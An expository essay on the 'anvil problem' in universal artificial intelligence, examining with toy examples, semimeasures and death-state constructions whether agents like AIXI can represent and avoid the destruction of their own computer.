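# Can a formal agent's model represent the destruction of its own computer?

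## The question and the formal agents it is asked about

A formal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has received so far and returns its next action. Theorists use such models to work out what an ideal reasoner would do, whatever program or hardware it runs on. Running the rule, however, requires a physical computer, which might have a camera for input and a robot arm for output. Suppose the arm can lift a heavy weight and release it directly above the computer. If it does, the computer breaks, and nothing receives the camera's signal or computes the rule any longer.

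A bystander can easily describe the destruction of an agent's computer (the *machine*, from here on), but it is hard to find the part of the agent's own model that corresponds to it. In the usual formalism, the agent's beliefs are probabilities over strings of future inputs, and no such string obviously represents the destruction of the machine that would receive them. This leads to the anvil problem, the worry that such an agent would drop an anvil on its machine because it cannot represent what that would do. Whether the worry is justified depends on details of the formalism, so the definitions come first.

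### Actions, percepts and histories

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an *action* and the environment returns a *percept*, an input that usually consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The *percept stream* is the sequence of all percepts. The *history* is the alternating record of actions and percepts, either up to some time or forever. A *policy* is a function from finite histories to actions, and for mathematical purposes the policy is the agent. An *environment* is a function that takes the history and the action just taken and returns a probability for each possible next percept. Those probabilities may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

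Suppose that the arm has two actions, raise and lower, and that the camera sends a one-bit percept, which is 1 when the weight is in view and 0 when it is not. Raising brings the weight into view nine times in ten (the grip sometimes slips), and lowering always takes it out of view. The policy is to raise the arm if the last percept was 0 or there has been no percept yet, and to lower it if the last percept was 1. Three cycles might go as follows.

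| Cycle | History so far | Action | Percept | Probability of that percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | raise | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | raise, 1 | lower | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | raise, 1, lower, 0 | raise | 1 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the entries in the last column gives 0.81, the probability of the percepts 1, 0, 1 when the actions are raise, lower, raise. The usual notation for this number is $\nu(e_{1:3} \,\|\, a_{1:3})$, where $\nu$ is the environment, the $e$'s are percepts and the $a$'s are actions. The double bar indicates that the environment assigns probabilities only to percepts, since the policy chooses the actions.

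If the arm has a third action, release, and the agent takes it in cycle 4 while the weight is hanging over the machine, the table needs a fourth row. It is not obvious what belongs in that row's percept column.

Hutter also pictures the arrangement as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. A model like this, in which the agent is outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts, is called a *Cartesian model*. In the physical set-up, however, the arm can reach the hardware that runs the agent's internal computation.

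### Reward, discounting and expected utility

So far the agent has no reason to prefer one history to another. Most of these models come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which the reward in each percept provides that reason. In the toy case, the reward equals the camera's bit, so the agent gains 1 whenever the weight is in view.

The sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, and infinite totals cannot be compared. Hutter avoids this in his introduction by fixing a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. The other remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies the reward in each cycle $t$ by a factor $\gamma_t$, where the factors for all cycles have a finite sum. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the three cycles in the table contribute $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac18 \cdot 1 = 0.625$.

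Discounting also prevents a less obvious failure, in which no policy is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. The environment gives a reward only the first time the agent takes action 1, and the reward is $1 - 1/t$ if that happens in cycle $t$. Without discounting, every policy that eventually takes the action does worse than one that waits a cycle longer, and a policy that waits forever gets nothing.

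A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the discounted sum of rewards is one such function on histories. Wyeth and Hutter allow a much wider choice, including functions that don't use a reward signal. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to every history in which the weight leaves the camera's view and comes back within the first ten cycles, and 0 to all others. Their main condition is continuity, which means that a long enough initial stretch of a history must determine its utility to any desired precision. Continuity rules out the example of the ever-postponed payment and guarantees that a best policy exists.

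*Expected utility* is the average of the utilities, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. An agent that knows the environment picks the policy with the highest expected utility. In the toy case, with discounted reward as the utility, the policy that always raises the arm has an expected reward of 0.9 in every cycle. Since the factors $2^{-t}$ sum to 1, its expected utility is also 0.9. The alternating policy from the table has an expected utility of about 0.62, so the agent should keep the arm up.

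Probabilities and utilities are both defined over a set called the *outcome space*. In the standard treatment, its elements are infinite histories, but a modeller may choose others. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts its future discounted reward directly from the history and the next action, whereas most agents of this family predict percepts.

### AIXI

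In the calculation above, the agent knew the environment. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a proposal for how an ideal agent would act when it does not. AIXI uses computer programs as hypotheses about the environment. Each program reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each. The agent discards any program whose output does not match the percepts the agent has received.

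Infinitely many programs match any finite history, and their predictions differ, so the agent needs a way to rank them. AIXI ranks them by a *simplicity prior*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting sequences. A program $n$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-n}$, the chance of producing it with $n$ coin tosses, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Three programs will do for an illustration, with lengths that are invented and far too small:

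- an 8-bit program that prints 1 whatever the agent does;
- a 10-bit program that prints 1 after "raise" and 0 after "lower";
- a 14-bit program that does the same for three cycles and prints 0 ever after.

The 8-bit program has the greatest weight at the start, but it fails in cycle 2, when the percept is 0. The other two programs fit all three cycles, and their weights, $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-14}$, are in the ratio 16 to 1. If these were the only hypotheses, the agent would now assign a probability of about 94 per cent to the plain rule and 6 per cent to the rule with the late change. It would therefore expect a reward of about 0.94 from raising the arm in cycle 4 and no reward from lowering it.

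AIXI does this with all programs at once, and it looks ahead over the whole future where the illustration looked one cycle ahead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives the definition in its general form. Take a countable set of environments, the *hypothesis class*, and give each environment $\nu$ in it a positive prior weight $w_\nu$. The mixture environment is the weighted sum

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

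and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under $\xi$. For AIXI in the usual sense the class contains every environment that a program can compute (including probabilistic ones), and the weight is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. Learning needs no separate rule. Conditioning $\xi$ on the history automatically shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it well.

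*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights, although AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. Under a different prior, a different agent would be optimal. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it exactly, but it is the usual test case for questions about destruction because its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about what it would believe and do.

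AIXItl, a computable substitute for AIXI, applies an idea from Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each cycle, it runs every program up to length $l$ for at most $t$ steps and takes the best output. Hutter reports a computation time of order $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit of permitted length doubles the time.

### Semimeasures

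The description of AIXI so far has left out programs that print a few percepts and then stop printing, either because they halt or because they compute forever without further output. These programs predict the beginning of the percept stream but not the rest, and including them changes how the probabilities in the mixture add up.

Ordinary probabilities over strings obey a simple rule. If a string has probability 1/2, then the probabilities of its possible continuations by one symbol add up to 1/2, because something has to come next. A *semimeasure* obeys a weaker rule: the continuations may add up to less. Formally, it is a function $\nu$ from finite strings to numbers between 0 and 1 such that, for every string $x$,

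$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{b} \nu(xb),$$

where $b$ runs over the symbols that could come next. The difference between the two sides is the *semimeasure loss* at $x$.

Suppose a string $x$ has probability 0.5 and its continuations $x0$ and $x1$ have probability 0.2 each. The loss at $x$ is then 0.1. Given $x$, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with probability 0.4 each, and the remaining probability of 0.2 belongs to neither.

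A mixture of programs can produce such numbers. Suppose five groups of programs, each with a total weight of 0.1, print $x$. Two of the groups then print 0, two print 1, and the fifth prints nothing more. The remaining half of the weight belongs to programs that never print $x$. The loss need not recur at every step. Wyeth and Hutter give a semimeasure on binary strings that loses half its probability before the first symbol and none afterwards: the strings 0 and 1 have probability 1/4 each, the four strings of length two have 1/8 each, and so on.

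No algorithm can remove exactly the silent programs from the hypothesis class in advance. To see why, take any program $P$ and write a second program that first runs $P$ without printing and then, if $P$ halts, prints 1s for ever. The second program keeps printing exactly when $P$ halts. An algorithm that could tell which programs keep printing would therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Running a program for a long time does not settle the question either, since a program that has been silent for a billion steps may print on the next one.

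One can approximate the mixture from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight as its output appears. Martin, Everitt and Hutter point out in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that, because of the halting problem, no mixture that can be approximated this way both covers all computable probability measures and is itself a proper measure. So AIXI's beliefs still lose some probability. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter do not think that interpretation is required.

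### Three separate questions

The claim that an agent like AIXI "cannot conceive of its own death" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may have no bearing on the others.

The question can be whether any part of the outcome space, the set over which the agent's probabilities are defined, stands for the destruction of the machine. For the arm, this means asking what could fill the fourth row of the table and what would make one entry the right one. A percept of 0 is a candidate, but so far it means only that the weight is out of view.

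It can also be a claim about utility. Even if the modeller has found or added an outcome that stands for destruction, the utility function must assign it a number, and a function defined on infinite histories assigns numbers only to infinite histories. The number affects behaviour because the agent compares it with the utility it could get by holding on to the weight. If the outcome has no number, the agent needs a new rule for making that comparison.

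The claim can also be about what the agent could learn. An agent may include destruction among its outcomes, with a low enough utility, and still drop the weight because it thinks destruction is very unlikely to follow. Its probabilities come from its prior and its history, and its computer was still working in every history on which it has had to act. It may have watched the arm crush many other objects. Whether such evidence can raise the probability of destruction after "release" enough to affect the decision depends on which programs fit the history and how long they are.

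## Checking whether a model contains the destruction of its own machine

The anvil problem began as a blog comment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, was replying to a remark that one could build a working AI out of AIXItl given enough computing time. He answered that AIXI and AIXItl would both at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, credits the problem to him and explains his reasoning that neither agent can represent an outside event that changes its own computation. The agent would drop the anvil to test a hypothesis that predicts a reward for doing so.

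Rob Bensinger developed the remark into a full argument in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, working from Yudkowsky's notes. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Several of the replies below come from the comments on that post.

### The argument in premises

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Nothing on the screen can overwrite how he chooses buttons. Similarly, in AIXI's model, the policy stays fixed whatever the environment does. With the weight hanging over its machine, such an agent can consider whether a 0 or a 1 will follow "release", but if Bensinger is right, it cannot consider the possibility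 that nothing will.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Every outcome in the agent's model is an endless string of percepts.
2. The destruction of the machine is not equivalent to any such string.
3. An agent can predict or avoid an event only if something in its model stands for that event.
4. So the agent can neither predict nor avoid the destruction of its machine.
5. An agent in that position will sooner or later destroy its machine, if it has the means.

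The first three lines are premises, and the fourth follows from them. The fifth is a further claim about behaviour and needs its own support.

### Whether every outcome is endless

The first premise is false for AIXI as theorists usually define it, because the hypothesis class includes programs that stop printing but never stop computing. Cole Wyeth pointed out in a late comment on Bensinger's post that standard AIXI's hypotheses already include histories that terminate, even if nobody adds halting programs to the class. He conceded that the probability of termination eventually approaches zero, but saw no reason why termination could not be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. Wyeth and Hutter likewise explain the semimeasure loss by saying that the interaction may end at a finite time.

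Bensinger had himself conceded, in a footnote earlier in his series, that some programs in the class reach a digit that they never finish computing. Yet in the main text above that footnote, he denies that terminating sequences are among the hypotheses. His denial is correct for an agent that normalises the semimeasure at every step, an option he mentions in the footnote, because such an agent gives no probability to a stream that stops. Whether AIXI "thinks it is immortal" therefore depends on which version the speaker has in mind.

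Bensinger gave two further answers. The first is that programs that stop would get too little weight to matter, which is a point about learning and doesn't change the outcome space. The second is more damaging to his opponents. In an exchange with a commenter called Cyan, Bensinger wrote that even a halting program is closer to a prediction that everything, AIXI included, comes to an end than to a prediction of how the world would look without AIXI. A program that outputs nothing after "release" need not contain a computer, a weight or a floor. It predicts that no percept follows, but doesn't specify what happened in the room.

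### Whether destruction is equivalent to no string

Three AIXI researchers read drafts of the posts, and Bensinger published their comments anonymously. One rejected the second premise outright, arguing that receiving no more observations is not really different from receiving a fixed observation, such as "black", with a fixed reward. The reward could be neutral or the worst possible, and AIXI considers every computable option. The researcher therefore considered it a little arbitrary which of these scenarios people call death.

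This is partly right. A symbol can stand for whatever a modeller chooses, and Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that only maximises reward, a stream that stops can have exactly the same value as one that repeats a zero-reward percept. But the modeller has to specify what the symbols stand for. In the toy case, an endless run of 0s could stand for a crushed computer or for a weight that has rolled under the table, and the model alone doesn't determine which.

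Cyan, a practising statistician, disputed the premise on different grounds, arguing that the hypotheses are programs and the strings are only their output. A program may simulate a whole universe, including states in which the agent doesn't exist. Another commenter, V_V, sketched such a program. It carries out one action of the agent, ignores all later ones, and hands control to a subroutine called AGENT inside the simulated world. If that one action drops an anvil on AGENT, the program can predict that the rewards will fall.

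Such a program cannot contain the whole machine if the machine runs AIXI. AIXI's class contains only environments whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not computable even in this weak sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if one AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment lies outside the class. The same holds for an exact copy of the agent's own machine. V_V accepted this limit and supposed that AGENT would in fact be a weighted mixture of computable approximations.

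Representing destruction requires less than that. A program can treat the computer as a closed box that passes signals to the arm while it is whole and passes none once something has crushed it. The program doesn't have to describe how the box works inside, because it receives the agent's actions as input from outside.

Replying to Cyan, Bensinger said that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis but not every *indexical* one, meaning a hypothesis about one's location in the world. This concedes much of the second premise. A program can include the computer, its destruction, and the fact that signals to the arm pass through the computer. But no program in the class can represent that the *choice* of action takes place there, because the formalism feeds in the actions from outside every program, so the calculation still supplies the next action after the simulated anvil has landed.

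### Whether an agent can avoid what it does not represent

The third premise conflates prediction with avoidance. By definition, an agent can predict only what its model contains, but something other than prediction may still lead it to avoid an event.

Suppose the agent with the arm expects an endless run of 0s after "release", because the weight will be out of view. Its reward is the camera's bit, so it expects no reward from releasing the weight and 0.9 per cycle from holding it up. It therefore holds the weight, and the machine survives. Now suppose the reward is reversed, so that the agent gains 1 whenever the weight is *out* of view. The same prediction now gives "release" the highest possible expected reward. In both versions, the agent's model leaves out the machine's destruction, and whether the machine survives depends on the reward assigned to the mistaken prediction.

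The commenter dankane described a less accidental route to caution. AIXI might notice a large computer, which he called BRAIN, whose outputs match its own, and hypothesize that its outputs affect the world only through BRAIN. It could test this by slightly modifying BRAIN so that their outputs differ at a moment when little is at stake. It would then expect that if BRAIN were lost, its actions would no longer affect its inputs, which seems reason enough to be careful. Bensinger called the scenario reasonable but replied that BRAIN would remain a tool for AIXI, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. People experiment more freely on a useful toy than on what they take to be themselves. His dialogue adds that AIXI might expect to keep acting by some other route after losing its body, perhaps lifting heavier objects by telepathy without a clumsy robot in the way.

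But telepathy is only one of very many computable hypotheses, and Bensinger does not show that AIXI would favour it over the hypothesis that the arm simply stops moving. His case here depends on how much weight AIXI gives each hypothesis after a given history, and a claim about what AIXI can represent cannot settle that.

The step to self-destruction is the weakest in the argument. The specialist quoted above remarked that any learner, human or otherwise, may drop the anvil before learning that this is bad. Cyan said much the same of his children, who would have been maimed or killed long ago without their parents' precautions. In V_V's terms, the environment is *non-ergodic*, meaning that some mistakes are irreversible, so the agent cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error and needs innate knowledge or a tutor. Bensinger agreed that ignorance explains many such accidents but insisted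 that there is a second cause. A newborn that has never seen anything dangerous lacks data, but a Cartesian agent, he argued, starts from a biased prior that unlimited data would not correct. He told Cyan that his own criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI begins without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one.

Hutter thinks AIXI would arrive at a good enough model. Wyeth, who discussed the anvil problem with him, reports that Hutter expects it not to matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own arm move, and from such images it will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. This exception matters because the falling anvil would crush that part. Neither side has proved whether AIXI would destroy its machine or protect it.

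### Four cases

The destruction of the machine and the end of the percept stream can each happen without the other, but people on both sides of these exchanges tend to treat them as one event.

| The machine | The percept stream | Example |
|---|---|---|
| destroyed | ends | The weight crushes the only computer that runs the agent. |
| destroyed | continues | The weight crushes the computer, and another host resumes from a backup. |
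| intact | ends | Somebody cuts the camera cable, and the program waits for a percept that never comes. |
| intact | continues | The weight lands on the floor beside the computer. |

In the backup case, the agent continues on any host that holds its history and applies its policy, because an agent is defined as a policy. Even if the restoration takes a week, the history has no gap, since it counts cycles rather than days.

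The effect of cutting the cable depends heavily on hardware that the formalism leaves out. A program that waits for its next input will wait forever. If the computer instead samples the port at fixed intervals, and a dead line registers as 0, the stream continues as a run of 0s. The commenter KnaveOfAllTrades compared this to an operating system whose code doesn't mention unplugged devices. What the system receives depends on the signals, if any, that the computer sends when somebody unplugs a device.

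A commenter called itaibn0 proposed an example that falls between the rows of the table. In this example, one AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places, and each percept combines the readings from all of them, with a blank for any sensor that has stopped working. With three sites, a percept might be 1, 0, 1. After an accident at the second site, it becomes 1, blank, 1, and the agent's actions no longer have any effect there. The agent can experiment and learn that this happens whenever one of its machines breaks. itaibn0 asked whether the agent would then really behave irrationally about losing all of its machines.

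Another commenter, lmm, doubted that the agent could get from "I will receive blank input from New York" to "my goals are less likely to be fulfilled". itaibn0 answered that the agent can check whether its goals do become less likely to be fulfilled. If they don't, even an agent that knew itself to be a physical object would have no reason to mind. This seems right for the loss of any one site, because the agent still receives ordinary percepts to learn from. After the loss of the last machine, no percept arrives at all, but the agent would extrapolate from its experience and predict an endless series of blanks. If blanks have always come with low reward, this mistaken prediction will still lead the agent to avoid losing its last machine. itaibn0 set aside the case in which somebody cuts the cables *between* the sites, because the agent would then become several agents, each with its own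 stream of percepts, and it's no longer clear what it would learn.

### A check in three steps

Since one event can happen without the other, a model may contain only one of them, or both with no connection between them. Three questions distinguish these cases.

1. Does the outcome space contain histories that stop?
2. Does it contain a description of the machine?
3. Does anything in the model link the two, so that the state of the machine determines whether the history goes on?

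Running the four cases through a proposed link is a good way to test it. For example, a rule that stops the history whenever a computer breaks gives the wrong answer for the backup case. Here are the answers for four kinds of model.

| Model | Histories that stop | Description of the machine | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless strings of percepts | no | no | no |
| AIXI without normalisation | yes | not in the outcomes; possible inside a program | possible inside a program |
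| Markov decision process with a terminal state | yes | only if the modeller puts it in the states | only if the transition rule supplies it |
| Simulated physical world with the machine in it | only if the rule for percepts allows it | yes | only if the rule for percepts depends on the machine's state |

Two programs in AIXI's model could simulate the same room and the same falling weight, but differ once the weight lands on the computer, when one prints nothing more and the other goes on printing 0s. Both fit every history on which the agent has had to act. So does a third program that simulates no room and prints nothing after "release". AIXI's definition doesn't identify any of the three as the one in which the machine breaks. Martin and colleagues call a missing percept the agent's death, but that interpretation comes from outside the model. Of the four cases, it makes the cut cable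 a death but not the crushed computer with a backup.

A *Markov decision process* is a simpler kind of model, in which the environment is always in one of a set of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A *terminal state* is one in which the process ends. Suppose the states for the arm are "weight in view", "weight out of view" and "stopped", and "release" leads to "stopped" with probability 0.95. This model has histories that stop, but it contains no computer, and changing the label "stopped" to "machine destroyed" alters none of the calculations. In a chess program, the terminal state may be checkmate, after which the computer starts another game. To describe the machine, the modeller has to add information to the states, such as whether the computer is whole or crushed and whether a backup host is running. A transition rule then links the machine to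 the terminal state by ending the process when the computer is crushed and no backup is running.

A simulated world raises a different difficulty. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the first post of Bensinger's series, introduces an agent called Cai that believes it is the black middle tile in a three-by-three grid. Tiles are black, white or grey and change according to fixed laws. Cai sees four colours at a time, one for each neighbouring tile. A *bridge rule* connects the tiles to the colours Cai sees, so that a black neighbour appears as cyan, a white one as yellow and a grey one as magenta.

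One candidate law is that a black tile with white tiles on both sides turns white, unless a third white tile touches it. On that hypothesis, Cai's tile now has white to its left and right and black below, and only the white tile above keeps it black. If the upper tile were grey, the model would predict that Cai's tile turns white. If we count that as Cai's destruction, the model describes the event. But the bridge rule would still assign a colour to each of the four neighbours at the next moment, so the model would keep predicting colours after Cai was no longer there to see them. The modeller has to add the condition that there are no colours unless Cai's tile is black.

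More realistic simulations carry the same risk. If a program computes the agent's percepts from the electric field at certain points inside the computer, it will keep producing percepts after the weight has flattened the circuit, because those points still have a field. A model that contains the machine therefore needs a rule for when percepts stop, in addition to its physics.

### Two false positives

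An outcome in which the camera image goes black after "release" and stays black represents a dark room, unless the modeller has stipulated that it means destruction. A black image is a percept, which ordinarily implies that something receives it. The agent also receives this percept when somebody switches off the light, and it will have learnt from such episodes that the picture usually comes back. To make a black image stand for destruction, the modeller can reserve a percept for that purpose and stipulate that it never ends, whatever the agent does, which is how a death-state works.

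The same goes for garbled input. The commenter matheist imagined several AIXItl agents in one room, with cameras and mirrors, each able to plug into the others' inputs. If somebody drops an anvil on one of them, the rest read a garbage sequence. They might conclude that anvils cause garbage and low reward, and that they should stay away. Earlier in the thread, cromulented had objected that a twin's destruction doesn't end the survivor's input but only adds to it. Both can be right, because the survivors might learn to avoid anvils while still expecting to receive data, though bad data, after an anvil hits them.

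The second false positive is a sensor pointed at the machine itself. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes to fit AIXItl with a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors as a 0 or a 1. Combined with the camera, the scanner would let the agent learn how its body relates to its surroundings and how its computations correlate with its hardware. Xia thinks this knowledge would solve the problem. Bensinger replies that even if AIXI can predict the scanner's output, it will remain confident that damage to its body can never corrupt its memories.

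For example, suppose each percept consists of the camera's bit and a bit from a scanner, which reads the memory cell where the computer stored the camera's bit from cycle 1. That bit was 1. Before cycle 5, a spark flips the cell, and the scanner now reports 0. In the formal model, the history still begins with a camera bit of 1, because the policy is a function of the percepts the agent actually received, and the scanner's 0 is just added at the end. The physical computer reads the first camera bit from the cell, so it computes its next action from a history that begins with 0. The model contains a report about the cell, but no rule by which the cell's contents affect the choice of action.

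The scanner still provides useful evidence. With it, an agent could learn that sparks change cells and that the arm moves oddly afterwards, and some of its programs would come to describe the computer in detail. This helps with the question of whether the model contains a description of the machine, but it does not supply the link. No reading could show the agent the destruction of its own computer, because a report of erased cells has to come from a working scanner and reach a computer that is still running.

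## Representing destruction as the end of the percept stream

Since no percept can report the destruction of the agent's own computer, a modeller can try using the absence of a percept instead. Martin and colleagues do this with the probability that a semimeasure leaves unassigned. In their definition, an agent dies in cycle $t$ if it takes an action and the environment returns no percept. Given the history $h$ and the action $a_t$, the probability of death is

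$$L_\nu(h a_t) \;=\; 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h a_t),$$

where the sum runs over every percept that could come next.

Suppose the weight is hanging over the machine at the start of cycle 4, and the agent chooses "release". With probability 0.02, the grip sticks and the camera sends a 1. With probability 0.03, the weight lands beside the computer and the camera sends a 0. With the remaining probability, 0.95, the environment gives no percept, so the probability of death is 0.95. The percept entry in the fourth row of the toy table, which had no obvious value before, can now be "none".

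Once the percepts stop, the agent cannot act. A policy accepts only the empty history at the start and histories that end in a percept. The record "raise, 1, lower, 0, raise, 1, release" ends in an action, so the policy returns nothing for it and the interaction stops. Martin and colleagues find it natural to call this a kind of death. The argument relies only on the definition of a policy, so it holds regardless of why the percept is missing.

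Martin and colleagues also note that the definition allows any sequence of death probabilities, one for each cycle of a history, because infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses. To set a 1 per cent risk of death whenever the arm goes up, a modeller only has to scale down the percept probabilities after "raise" until they sum to 0.99.

This loss is a conditional probability, whereas the semimeasure loss defined earlier was a plain difference. For the earlier string with probability 0.5, Wyeth and Hutter's definition gives a loss of 0.1, and Martin and colleagues' definition gives 0.2.

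### The death-state

Another way to model death is to let the percepts continue but make them all the same. Reinforcement learning often does this with a state that the agent can never leave. These environments are defined over histories and have no explicit states, so Martin and colleagues define the *death-state* through a special percept, the *death-percept*. The agent is in the death-state if the environment is certain to return the death-percept in the current cycle and every later one, whatever the agent does. The agent dies in the first cycle for which this holds. The observation in the death-percept makes no difference, since the agent's actions no longer have any effect, but the reward affects how the agent values dying.

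An environment could contain a death-state and also have some chance of returning no percept, which would seem to give the agent two ways to die. Martin and colleagues remove the duplication by converting any environment $\nu$ into an environment $\nu'$ that has only the death-state:

1. Add a death-percept $d$ that is not among the existing percepts.
2. Keep the probabilities of all the existing percepts, and give $d$ the probability that was missing.
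3. Make $d$ permanent, so that once it has occurred it has probability 1 in every later cycle.
4. Set the reward in $d$ to zero.

For "release" in cycle 4, the conversion gives these probabilities.

| What follows "release" | Original environment $\nu$ | Converted environment $\nu'$ |
|---|---|---|
| percept 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| percept 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| percept $d$ | not available | 0.95 |
| no percept | 0.95 | 0 |

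The probabilities in $\nu'$ always sum to 1 over the enlarged set of percepts, so $\nu'$ is a proper measure. The death-percept must be new. If the modeller assigned the missing 0.95 to the existing percept 0, a 0 would sometimes mean that the weight had missed the computer and the agent could carry on, but step 3 would wrongly make that 0 permanent. Formally, the policy also needs an action for histories that contain $d$, but any action will do.

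Theorem 5 of the 2016 paper states that every policy has the same value in $\nu$ as in $\nu'$ after any history of ordinary percepts. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore behaves the same way in both environments.

In the proof, the value of a policy in $\nu'$ is a sum with one term for each future cycle and each string of percepts that could lead up to and include it. Each term is the reward in the string's last percept multiplied by the discount for that cycle and the probability of the string. Because $d$ is permanent, a string that contains $d$ and then returns to an ordinary percept has probability zero. The remaining strings either end in $d$ or contain only ordinary percepts. Those that end in $d$ contribute nothing, since their last reward is zero. Those with only ordinary percepts have the same probabilities in $\nu'$ as in $\nu$, because step 2 left those probabilities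 alone, so their terms add up to the value of the policy in $\nu$.

The toy case shows the cancellation in numbers. One policy releases the weight in cycle 4 and raises the arm in every later cycle. If a machine that survives the release is safe from then on, and the discount is $2^{-t}$, cycle 4 contributes $\tfrac{1}{16} \cdot 0.02$. The later cycles, whose discounts also sum to $\tfrac{1}{16}$, contribute $\tfrac{1}{16} \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.9$. The total is about 0.004, compared with 0.1125 for keeping the arm up throughout. In $\nu'$, every cycle from the fourth on has one more term, 0.95 times a reward of zero, so the total is the same.

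Theorem 5 depends on how the value function counts rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare two definitions that agree for proper measures but not for semimeasures. The older, *iterative* definition counts a reward only if it belongs to a history that goes on forever. The *recursive* definition, which Martin and colleagues use, counts each reward when it arrives. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and the other earns a tiny reward followed by endless zeros. Under the iterative definition, the first action has a value of 0, so the agent takes the second. Converting the environment adds an endless run of death-percepts after the first action's reward. That reward then counts and the agent switches to the first action, so Theorem 5 fails under the iterative definition.

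The agreement between two such different formalisms seems to be weaker evidence that both capture something general about death than Martin and colleagues think. They built $\nu'$ out of $\nu$, step by step, so that the values would agree, and any misfit between $\nu$ and real destruction carries over to $\nu'$. The theorem is still useful to a modeller whose methods require probabilities that sum to one, because it shows how to meet that requirement without changing what the agent does.

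Applying the recipe to AIXI's own mixture produces a measure outside AIXI's hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter cite a standard result that any proper measure that can be approximated from below is also computable. If the converted mixture could be approximated from below, it would be computable. The original mixture would then be computable too, because the two have the same values on ordinary percepts. The original isn't computable, so the converted mixture can't be approximated from below, as membership in the class requires.

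### Stopped histories as outcomes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* emphasises that $\nu(x)$ is the probability of a string that begins with $x$ and may go on for any length. The semimeasure $\nu$ therefore does not directly assign a probability to the stream stopping after $x$. That event has so far appeared only as a shortfall in a sum.

Wyeth and Hutter turn the shortfall into an ordinary probability. Their extension theorem covers every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1. For each one, there is exactly one probability measure $P$, defined on the finite and infinite strings together, such that

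$$\nu(x) \;=\; \sum_{y} P(xy) \;+\; P(x\mathcal{A}^\infty)$$

for every finite string $x$. Here $y$ runs over all finite strings, including the empty one, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of symbols. $P(xy)$ is the probability that the stream consists of exactly $xy$ and then stops. The last term is the probability of an endless stream that begins with $x$.

It is easy to see what $P$ must assign to a finite string. A stream that begins with $x$ either stops there or continues with some symbol $b$. Subtracting the streams that continue from all those that begin with $x$ leaves

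$$P(x) \;=\; \nu(x) - \sum_b \nu(xb),$$

which is the semimeasure loss at $x$. The rest of the proof is a routine use of Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard tool for building a measure on a large family of sets from its values on simple ones. $P$ obeys the ordinary laws of probability, with nothing missing.

The idea is older than the 2025 theorem. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, credits Leonid Levin with introducing measures on finite and infinite strings together, and notes that they are equivalent to semimeasures. He also describes a physical picture that goes back to Levin, in which a machine reads an endless series of coin tosses and prints symbols that it can never erase. Its output may be finite or infinite. Levin proved that every semimeasure that an algorithm can approximate from below describes the output of some such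 machine. In this picture, $P(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints $x$ and nothing more.

Wyeth and Hutter's Example 8, the binary semimeasure that loses half its probability before the first symbol, shows how the calculation goes. Every string of length $n$ above zero has probability $2^{-n-1}$, so

$$P(\text{empty string}) = 1 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac12.$$

For the string 0, the same subtraction gives $P(0) = \tfrac14 - \tfrac18 - \tfrac18 = 0$. The result is also 0 for every longer string, so a stream that has started never stops. Half of the probability lies on the empty string, and the other half is spread evenly over the infinite strings. One could produce this distribution by tossing a coin once to decide whether to print anything and, if so, tossing it again for each symbol, forever.

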